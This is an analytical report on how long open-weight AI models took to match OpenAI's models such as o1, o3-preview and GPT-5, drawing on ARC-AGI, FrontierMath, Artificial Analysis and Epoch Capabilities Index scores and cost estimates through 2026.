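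Raschka's figures still partly support the view that the copiers kept pace. R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But these figures measure each model's lag at release, when it was smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open model. The lag also did not shrink steadily from one model to the next, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024.

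The gap in points on the Intelligence Index can change quickly. The versions of the index differ, so the scores are comparable only within each row.

| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | 6 | Artificial Analysis |
| 17 June | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 | yaroslavvb |
| 23 October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 | Willison |
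| 28 October, new version | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 | IT之家 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 | Tom's Hardware |

The April row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and the last from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap grew from 3 points to 12 in five days because Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, not because of any new model. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), the rebuilt index gives 60% of its weight to private tests or tests with hidden answers, where open models did worse. The gap then widened to 18 points, mostly because of the release of Claude Fable 5.2.

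One follower briefly passed OpenAI. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, while OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. Moonshot did not release the weights until 4 November, after Artificial Analysis had changed the index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, and Zvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it was one of several models tied at 62 on the new version, 15 points above Kimi.

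## The o3 announced in December 2024 and the o3 released in April 2025

OpenAI gave the name o3 to two different models. It presented test results for the first on 20 December 2024 but never released it. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tested that model, now calls it o3-preview. OpenAI released the second on 16 April 2025, and it scored much lower on two of the tests OpenAI had highlighted in December. Anyone who responded to R1's release in January 2025 by saying that OpenAI already had o3 was talking about o3-preview.

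### What OpenAI showed in December

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge and people find most of them easy, but language models did badly on them for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

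ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose. The main test used 100 semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize does not publish these, but a few outside companies may have seen them. The token counts and times in the table are for these 100 puzzles.

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
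| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens at both levels, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. According to ARC Prize, the higher level used 172 times as much computation as the lower. The increase raised the semi-private score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling of computation. OpenAI did not explain how the system picked an answer from 1,024 attempts. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while another model judged which were promising, but he called this speculation.

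OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. ARC Prize could not tell how much this had helped, because it had no version without that training to test. It mentioned in the same post that a large ensemble of programs from its own contest, each of which needed little computing power, could score 81% on another private set of puzzles. People had written those programs specially for ARC-AGI, whereas o3-preview was a general model, but the 81% shows that a score in the high seventies did not require OpenAI's method.

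FrontierMath, the other test, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 solved over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute", while no other model on the market managed 2%. Nobody outside OpenAI had checked this figure. Epoch AI, which runs the test, explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI's funding became public only on the day of the o3 announcement. The FrontierMath result was weaker evidence than the ARC-AGI result, which an outside body had measured, though none of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

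### What each puzzle cost

Estimates of what o3-preview cost to run differ by a factor of ten, although the token count behind them never changed. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and it twice changed which model's price it used.

| Date of estimate | Model whose price ARC Prize used | Price per million tokens | Low compute, per puzzle | High compute, per puzzle |
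|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,400 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first row is a reconstruction. Willison noted at the time that the low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. The run used 111 million tokens, which works out to $60 per million, the same price as o1. ARC Prize did not disclose the cost of the high-compute run. Willison multiplied the low-compute cost by 172 and got $1.15 million for the 400 puzzles, or about $2,900 each. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* gave ARC Prize's original estimate as around $3,000 per task.

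The March figures are based on the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* quotes Mike Knoop, another co-founder of ARC Prize, who considered o1-pro "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of how much test-time compute it used. At o1-pro's price, the low-compute run came to $200 a puzzle and the high-compute run to 172 times that, or $34,400. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* printed the larger figure as $3,400, which is close to the original estimate but apparently the result of a dropped digit.

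In December 2025 ARC Prize began basing its cost estimates on the price of o3-pro, a more closely related model. Its current estimates are about a third higher than the first ones and less than a seventh of those widely reported in the spring of 2025. ARC Prize's results table still lists $167 a puzzle for the low-compute run on the public set, a figure based on the o1-pro price it used earlier. At o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, the figure would be about $22.

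All these figures are retail prices, so they do not show what OpenAI spent. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. By every estimate o3-preview cost more than that, and by the latest estimate it cost around 900 times as much at high compute.

### What OpenAI released in April

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini together on 16 April 2025. ARC Prize tested both within a week and reported the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The costs in the table are for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize introduced in March.

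| | o3, low setting | o3, medium setting | o4-mini, low setting | o4-mini, medium setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 41% | 53% | 21% | 42% |
| Score on ARC-AGI-2 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | $1.22 | $2.52 | $0.05 | $0.23 |

In December, "low" meant six long attempts at each puzzle, but for the released model it meant a setting that keeps reasoning short. The fairest available comparison is between o3-preview's 75.7% and the released model's 53%, and even there o3-preview used far more computation.

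OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model from the one announced in December 2024. The released model could read images. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products and had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles. It had less test-time compute available than the December model. OpenAI also described it as smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

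Fewer attempts probably explain only a small part of the drop. Between 1,024 attempts and six, each halving of computation lowered the score by 1.6 points. At that rate, going from six attempts to one would lower it from 75.7% to about 72%. The first few attempts usually help more than later ones, so the real loss could be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to explain a fall to 53%. The smaller model, the shorter reasoning and the lack of ARC-AGI training probably account for most of the rest. Technical failures contributed a little, because o3 at medium returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked those wrong.

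ARC Prize also tested o3 at its high setting, where it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and failed or timed out on the rest. It got 82% of those answers right, but it tended to finish the easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard and asked people not to report it as a score, so it does not show that the released o3 could match o3-preview when given more time.

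### Why Epoch AI measured 10% on FrontierMath

On 18 April Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath results. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the released o3 solved about 10% of the problems and o4-mini solved between 15% and 19%. Epoch AI, quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, suggested that OpenAI's figure of 25% might be higher because OpenAI used a different set of problems, a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run code or use other tools) or more test-time compute.

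The different problem sets are unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI probably used an early version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290. A score of 25% on the 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all of the earlier problems, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still score 15.5%.

The scaffold could greatly affect the score. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini at its high setting solved over 32% of FrontierMath when it could run Python code, while Epoch AI got 11% from the same model with its own scaffold. This threefold difference is larger than the one for o3, and both organisations could test o3-mini. Epoch AI could not say how much of the difference came from the scaffold, because OpenAI had not fully described its method.

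OpenAI's own December figures are the best evidence for test-time compute. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch AI's later result. The 25% was therefore the top of OpenAI's own range, and OpenAI reached it with computation it did not offer to customers in April. In *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, Gülen (2025) reported OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released o3 for speed. The match between the two lower scores might be partly a coincidence, since OpenAI tested o3-preview and Epoch AI tested the released model. Still, OpenAI did not hide its lower score, and people who cited only the 25% made its lead look larger than the announcement justified.

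### How cheaply OpenAI could serve the new level

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1. It was the first model of the o3 generation that the public could use, and it beat both o1 and the later full-size o3 on Epoch AI's version of FrontierMath. For people who count only released models, it was a better answer to R1 than o3-preview. Its success was narrower, though. On ARC-AGI-2 o3-mini scored 0%, according to Data Phoenix, against 0.3% for R1, so both failed almost all of those puzzles.

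OpenAI's o4-mini offered some of the released o3's ability at a much lower price. At its medium setting it scored 42% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as o3 at its low setting, and cost less than a fifth as much to run on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The saving over older models was even larger. The Decoder reported that o4-mini at its low setting cost about five cents a puzzle, while o1-pro cost roughly $11 to do about as well on ARC-AGI-1. That ratio of about 220 is only approximate, because ARC Prize's table lists the five cents as the cost on ARC-AGI-2.

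These small models matched the released o3 at low cost, but they did not match o3-preview. GPT-5, which OpenAI released 230 days after the December announcement, scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.51 a puzzle, according to a table that Kellogg (2025) discussed in *Bluesky Thread*. That was ten points below o3-preview's low-compute score, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The same table lists a program by an individual researcher, Eric Pang, that scored 77.1% for $2.56 a puzzle. Pang built it around Grok 4, xAI's closed model, which scored 66.7% on its own. So by September 2025 one outsider could match o3-preview's low-compute result at a tenth of the price by organising the search well around a model that anyone could pay to use.

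OpenAI's products seem to have taken about a year to reach the high-compute level at an ordinary price. When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* called the model's efficiency gains "stark" and compared GPT-5.2 Pro's cost with the roughly $4,500 per puzzle it had taken to score 88% a year earlier.

### What kind of lead this was

Chollet saw the result as a real advance in method. He argued that running GPT-4 with more computation could not have produced these scores, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. The April results partly support him. Without direct training on the puzzles, and with much less computation than o3-preview, the released o3 still beat o1 by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize observed that models which write a single chain of thought usually levelled off at around 30%, and it did not think larger base models or ordinary chains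 of thought could easily explain o3's 53%. But nobody outside OpenAI knew whether o3 used a new method, and the gain could have come mostly from putting more computation into o1's approach.

Test-time compute clearly produced some of the lead. It accounts for the last 11.8 points on ARC-AGI-1 and probably for much of the gap between OpenAI's two FrontierMath figures. A rival with a similar model and enough chips could get the same improvement. But test-time compute cannot explain the whole lead, because o3-preview with six attempts already scored far above anything OpenAI had released.

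OpenAI never sold o3-preview, the model it announced in December 2024. The o3 it released in April 2025 was smaller and weaker, and came out after Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement still had substance, because ARC Prize had itself run its test on o3-preview and got the scores OpenAI presented.

The reply to R1 is therefore right that OpenAI had a stronger model in December 2024, but OpenAI could use less of that strength than the headline scores suggest. A model that costs $4,560 a puzzle might still be worth running inside the company, for instance to produce training data, as gwern suggested, but it would not have helped OpenAI keep customers who were comparing R1 with o1.

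### Which date to count from

Counting from o3's announcement rather than its release adds 117 days to any measured lag behind it, which is enough to reverse the conclusion when the lag is short. DeepSeek's two reasoning models, R1 and R1-0528, each came within two points of the corresponding OpenAI model on Artificial Analysis' index. The table shows how long DeepSeek took each time, using 12 September 2024 as o1's announcement date and 5 December as its release date.

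| | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Days after OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|
| R1, following o1 | 130 | 46 |
| R1-0528, following o3 | 159 | 42 |

DeepSeek was four days faster the second time measured from OpenAI's release, but 29 days slower measured from the announcement. Both figures are correct, so whether DeepSeek seems to have been keeping pace or OpenAI pulling away depends on the starting date.

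Release dates are usually the better choice, because the follower's date is also a release date. DeepSeek must have had R1-0528 for some time before releasing it, and measuring from OpenAI's announcement to DeepSeek's release includes DeepSeek's delay but not OpenAI's. An announcement date is more useful for estimating when OpenAI first had a capability, since a company can use a model internally long before selling it. However, that date must be paired with the scores of the model announced then. R1-0528's performance was close to that of the released o3, so the 159 days between the December announcement and R1-0528's release do not measure how long DeepSeek took to match o3-preview.

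### When an open model matched o3-preview

In December 2024 ARC Prize called for an open-source replication of o3. Among the results ARC Prize's *Results* lists from June 2026 onwards, the first open-weight model to score above 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 is Inkling, with 79.5%. Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released it with full weights on 15 July 2026, 572 days after the o3 announcement. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the last phase of Inkling's training used data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

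Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a day later, and it also passed o3-preview's high-compute score. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.77 a puzzle, about 1/34 of o3-preview's cost at low compute and 1/6,000 of its cost at high compute. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, Moonshot expected to publish the full weights by the end of the month and charged $15 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.77 pays for at most about 51,000 tokens, so Kimi K3 used fewer tokens per puzzle than o3-preview did in a single attempt.

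An open model had probably reached o3-preview's lower score, 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, before July. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). CAISI calculates scores somewhat differently from ARC Prize, but in ARC Prize's results Inkling scored only 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Two other models that scored 40% and 42% on ARC-AGI-2 got 84% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. V4 Pro would very likely have passed 75.7% too. Epoch AI's table dates its release to 24 April 2026, so the lag would be at most 490 days, or about sixteen months.

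ARC-AGI-2 also gives some idea of when open systems overtook o3-preview on harder puzzles. Before that test existed, ARC Prize expected o3 to score below 30% on it even at high compute, and Data Phoenix later reported an estimate of 4% at low compute. V4 Pro scored 46%, well above both figures. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC, the open-source winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest, scored 24%. That is far above the low-compute estimate, but NVARC's makers built it for this one task, and its score comes from a different private set of puzzles.

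Sixteen to nineteen months is several times longer than the 130 days DeepSeek took to reach o1's first AIME score. Much of the delay reflects how long it took anyone to make that performance affordable, since OpenAI's own GPT-5 had not reached o3-preview's score nearly eight months after the announcement. Open models might have reached it sooner if their developers had been willing to pay for many attempts at each puzzle. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for Amodei's prediction that each step would be harder to copy than the last.

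The scores from 2026 may also mean less than those from 2024, because developers had spent a long time working on ARC-AGI by then. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company Poetiq reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 by changing the prompts and code around GPT-5.2, and that one observer doubted the approach would transfer to other problems. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on ARC-AGI puzzles, so the same doubt applies to its score, which the open models had to match.

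## How long open models took to reach each OpenAI release

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) suits this comparison better than ARC-AGI, which covers one kind of puzzle, or the Artificial Analysis index, which Artificial Analysis has rebuilt too often to allow a comparison over two years. Epoch AI calculates all the scores in an edition together, so they share one scale. The May 2026 edition covers OpenAI's main reasoning models and most of the open models that followed. In that edition, open-weight models took 130 days to pass o1-preview, 220 to pass o1, 286 to pass o3 and 256 to pass GPT-5.

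### How the ECI works

Most models have taken only some of the available benchmarks, and the benchmarks themselves have changed as models improved. The ECI deals with this using a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The expected score on a benchmark is:

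score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should answer half the questions correctly. If the slope a is 0.1, a model ten points above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model forty points above it 98%. A fitting program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can then share a scale, as long as other models took tests that overlap with both.

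The equation depends only on differences between C and D, so the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Always scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes both.

R1 matched o1 in contest mathematics but trailed it in factual recall and code editing. The ECI combines results like these into a single score, which does not show a model's individual strengths and weaknesses. R1's score is 139.86, about four points above o1-preview and three below o1.

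Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty of each score by bootstrapping. It resamples the benchmark results at random, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and then refits the whole index. Repeating this many times shows how much a model's score depends on the particular results available for it. The intervals are wide, running from 139.83 to 148.65 for o1, whose point estimate is 142.83, and from 137.43 to 145.18 for R1.

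Two models can differ in capability even when their intervals overlap. The intervals of recent models nearly all extend about twice as far above the estimate as below it, and even GPT-5 has an interval, from 146.38 to 157.62. Much of the uncertainty therefore probably comes from the whole scale stretching or shrinking when the mix of results changes, which moves neighbouring models together without changing their order. A later edition from Epoch AI has almost the same scores with much narrower 90% intervals. It puts o1 at 142.67 (140.92 to 143.72) and o3 at 147.06 (145.34 to 148.51).

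### Release by release

All scores in the table come from the May 2026 edition. The last column gives the best open-weight model up to that point, with the number of days since the OpenAI release.

| OpenAI release | Score | First open-weight model with a higher score | Days between | Closest before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 135.97 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.86 | 130 | DeepSeek-V3: 133.13 (day 105) |
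| o1, 17 December 2024 | 142.83 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507: 145.81 | 220 | R1-0528: 142.19 (day 162) |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 147.27 | Kimi K2.5: 148.22 | 286 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 146.46 (day 229) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6: 151.60 | 256 | GLM-5.1: 149.94 (day 243) |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 153.72 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 168 | Kimi K2.6: 151.60 (day 130) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 112 | Kimi K2.6: 151.60 (day 74) |
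| GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 156.13 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 84 | Kimi K2.6: 151.60 (day 46) |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 158.22 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 35 | Kimi K2.6: 151.60 (already out) |

The o1 date is for the version in Epoch AI's list. The lag for o1 is 232 days if counted from 5 December, when OpenAI first released the finished model. For o3, it is 403 days if counted from the model's announcement.

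Three of the four lags would each be shorter if one open model had scored slightly higher. R1-0528 scored 0.64 points below o1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.81 below o3. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 below GPT-5, although Epoch AI's list doesn't record whether its weights are public. The intervals are several points wide, so none of these margins means much.

R1-0528 did much worse on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index, where it was within two points of o3. On the ECI it scored five points below o3 and slightly below o1, which OpenAI had released more than five months before R1-0528.

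The lags for OpenAI's other releases were in the same range or shorter. R1-0528 passed o3-mini after 117 days. Kimi K2.5 passed o3-pro after 231 days, by less than a tenth of a point, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 Pro after 195 days. GPT-5.1 scored 149.71, slightly below GPT-5, so Kimi K2.6 passed it after 158 days. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, never led the open models. It was released 38 days after R1 and scored two points lower.

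Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, made the four passing models in the first rows. The best open model on any date is the best of many attempts, so the table makes any one rival look faster than it was. DeepSeek took 286 days to pass o1 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 66 days longer than Alibaba took. None of DeepSeek's models with an ECI score had passed o3 by the end of May 2026, more than thirteen months after o3's release.

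DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, has no score in the list. If it beat GPT-5.2, the lag for GPT-5.2 would be 134 days. It is unlikely to have done so, because Kimi K2.6 scored two points below GPT-5.2 on the ECI, and Artificial Analysis still ranked Kimi K2.6 joint first among open models on 30 April.

The evidence for the months after May comes from other scales. On SemiAnalysis' composite, open models took about six months to pass GPT-5.2, so its lag may turn out shorter than GPT-5's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on two narrower measures. In October 2026 the best open model for cyber security, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Raschka puts the December lag on a general index at only 93 days.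 These sources use different tests and counting rules, so they cannot show whether the lag grew or shrank during 2026.

### How the capability gap rose and fell

The next table compares OpenAI's best model with the best open-weight model on particular dates. It includes the more expensive Pro versions where the ECI has a score for them.

| Date | OpenAI's best | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
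|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | Phi-4 | 11.7 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4 |
| 25 July 2025 | o3-pro | Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 2.3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 4.2 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 |
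| 27 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | 6.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | 7.8 |

The day before o1-preview came out, OpenAI had almost no lead over open models, as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with GPT-4o. The next day, OpenAI's first reasoning models opened a gap of more than seven points, and o1 later widened it to nearly twelve, the largest in the table. Five weeks after that, R1 had closed three-quarters of that gap. This helps explain why R1 caused such a shock, but the remaining quarter also supports those who said OpenAI was still ahead.

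R1's three-point gap lasted 86 days, until OpenAI released o3. The gap of about two points after Alibaba's release in late July 2025 lasted only 13 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5. Open models could have appeared almost level with OpenAI's in the first week of August and falling behind in December.

The gap twice fell to three points or less in 2025, but on these scores it stayed at about six or more through the first five months of 2026. Open models barely improved in the autumn of 2025. None beat Alibaba's July release for 129 days, and DeepSeek-V3.2 then beat it by less than a point. From GPT-5's release to GPT-5.5's, OpenAI's best score rose by 9.4 points and the best open score by 5.8.

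Some of this apparent standstill could come from an error in the score for Alibaba's model. Its interval runs from 142.32 to 152.99, and if the true score was a point or two lower, open models improved more steadily than the table suggests. Without the Pro versions, the gap narrowed slightly, from 7.3 points after GPT-5.2 to 6.6 after GPT-5.5.

### Three, four or six months

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models were an average of four months behind the best closed models from any company. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

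They tested for a significant difference with the same bootstrap refits, comparing the two models within each refit so that movements of the whole scale largely cancelled out. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This is a reasonable way to test whether the data rule out a tie, but a generous way to decide who has caught up. If more benchmark results made the scores more precise, the measured lag would also tend to grow, even if no model changed.

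With a stricter rule, under which the open model needed the higher point estimate, Epoch AI got six months. The published scores show how this works:

- On 1 January the best open model was DeepSeek-V3.2, which was still below o3. That made the lag 260 days.
- On 27 January Kimi K2.5 passed o3 and o3-pro but not GPT-5, so the lag dropped to 173 days. It then grew by a day each day, to 255.
- On 20 April Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag dropped to 153 days. By 28 May it was 191.

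Averaging all 148 days in this way gives about seven months, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure. Both figures are closer to the stricter estimate than to the four months in Epoch's headline.

The size of the gap also fits the longer estimates better. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on the index, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. According to its later edition, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, closed models need about seven months to gain 8 points.

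The stricter lag is still shorter than the 256 days between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 because the two calculations start from different models. The release-by-release table counts from a model that the follower has already passed, while Epoch AI's daily lag counts from the first model that the follower has not matched. Kimi K2.6 scored well above GPT-5, so the time since GPT-5's release overstates how far behind Kimi K2.6 was.

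Epoch AI had previously estimated, in October 2025, a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) therefore described the gap as "widening slightly". The two estimates are poor evidence of widening, because the earlier one averaged over almost three years, from January 2023, and the later one over only five months.

The seven points in October and the eight in May are not comparable either, because adding new benchmark results changes old scores. The October edition put o3 at 144.16, nearly 6 points below GPT-5, while the May edition put the two models less than 3 points apart.

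In the May edition alone, OpenAI's best model led the best open model by an average of 5.0 points during 2025 and 8.1 points from January to May 2026. Without the Pro versions, the averages are 4.8 and 7.2. The gap seems to have widened more than one would infer from Epoch AI's two headline figures, though a single strong open model released early in 2026 could have reversed much of the change.

Chinese models have lagged American ones by longer than open models have lagged closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Until the autumn of 2024, the best open model was often American, like Llama 3.1 405B, so the lag for open models could be shorter than the lag for Chinese ones. After that, the first open model to pass each of OpenAI's reasoning models was Chinese, which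 makes the two comparisons harder to separate.

These figures describe the best open model, which may be far too large for a home computer. The first Kimi K2, for example, had about a trillion parameters. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the best models.

### Did later models take longer to copy?

If Amodei was right that later steps would be harder to copy than the first, the lags should have lengthened after o1-preview.

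The time open models took to match an OpenAI release at first grew, from 130 days to 220 and then 286, but it fell to 256 days for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of every scored open model for at least 168 days, so followers had not returned to their speed of January 2025. The May edition is too early to show whether they were slower or faster than they had been with GPT-5.

With only four completed lags, small errors in the scores could change the pattern. The table shows how many days open models took to catch up, defined as scoring within a given margin of the OpenAI model.

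| Margin allowed | o1-preview | o1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 220 | 286 | 256 |
| 1 point | 130 | 162 | 229 | 243 |
| 2 points | 130 | 162 | 100 | 173 |
| 3 points | 105 | 34 | 100 | 173 |

With a margin of one point, the lag lengthens at every step, consistent with Amodei's argument, although the figure for GPT-5 depends on counting GLM-5.1 as open. With two points, o3 is the quickest to match. With three, R1 counts as matching o1 after 34 days, which is close to how people saw it at the time. At every margin, open models took longer to match GPT-5 than to match either of the o1 models, so the lag probably lengthened between the first reasoning models and GPT-5. The differences that would show whether it rose steadily, or jumped and then levelled off, are too small for the ECI to measure reliably.

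Open models were catching up faster before o1 appeared. On the same index, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to pass the original GPT-4, 497 days after GPT-4's release, but it passed GPT-4o after only 71 days. Reasoning models interrupted that trend, though even the longest later lag, for o3, was little more than half as long as GPT-4's. By this measure, Altman's prediction after R1 that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years holds up well.

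The training computation estimates that Epoch AI lists support part of Amodei's explanation. GPT-4.5 used roughly a hundred times as much computation as R1 and still scored lower. In early 2025, a company could evidently gain more by adding reasoning training than by building a much larger model without it, which is what he meant by a crossover point.

The evidence gives less support to Amodei's claim that later steps would be expensive to copy. Kimi K2.5, released a year after R1, passed o3 with only about 1.7 times R1's estimated computation. Most of Moonshot's improvement must have come from something other than added computation, such as better methods, better data or distillation. Amodei had allowed for falling costs, but such savings also let followers catch up without matching the leaders' spending.

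His assumptions still predict roughly the right lag. GPT-5 used an estimated 14 times as much computation as Alibaba's best open model of the previous month. If both sides' computation grows fourfold a year, and shared improvements in method make that computation four times as useful each year, a follower with a fourteenth of the leader's computation should be about eleven months behind. Open models took between eight and nine months to pass GPT-5. The agreement may be partly luck, since Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's computation "speculative" and the two fourfold rates are rough guesses.

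## Whether public benchmarks understate the gap

Many of the scores used to estimate these lags come from public tests, whose questions any developer can read. On private tests, open models have taken nearly twice as long to catch up. Training for the public tests explains only part of that difference, and a test of a single skill can make open models look further behind than they are. These comparisons exclude models that OpenAI and its rivals have built but not released.

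### How a follower can look closer than it is

A developer can build reinforcement-learning environments that imitate a public test's tasks without showing its model the answers. The model may then improve more on the test than on the work the test is supposed to represent. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories can currently keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index that they can imitate this way. He presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, because they want to appear close behind, but he still considers their models strong. He says open models are very far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks, but do unexpectedly well on countless others. When he uses open models, he finds that they handle long contexts less well and that he has to restart sessions more often.

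A follower also knows which scores it has to match, because OpenAI publishes a table of results with each new model. A rival can concentrate on those tests before releasing its own model. OpenAI also chooses which tests to report, but it has no rival's score to match when it releases first.

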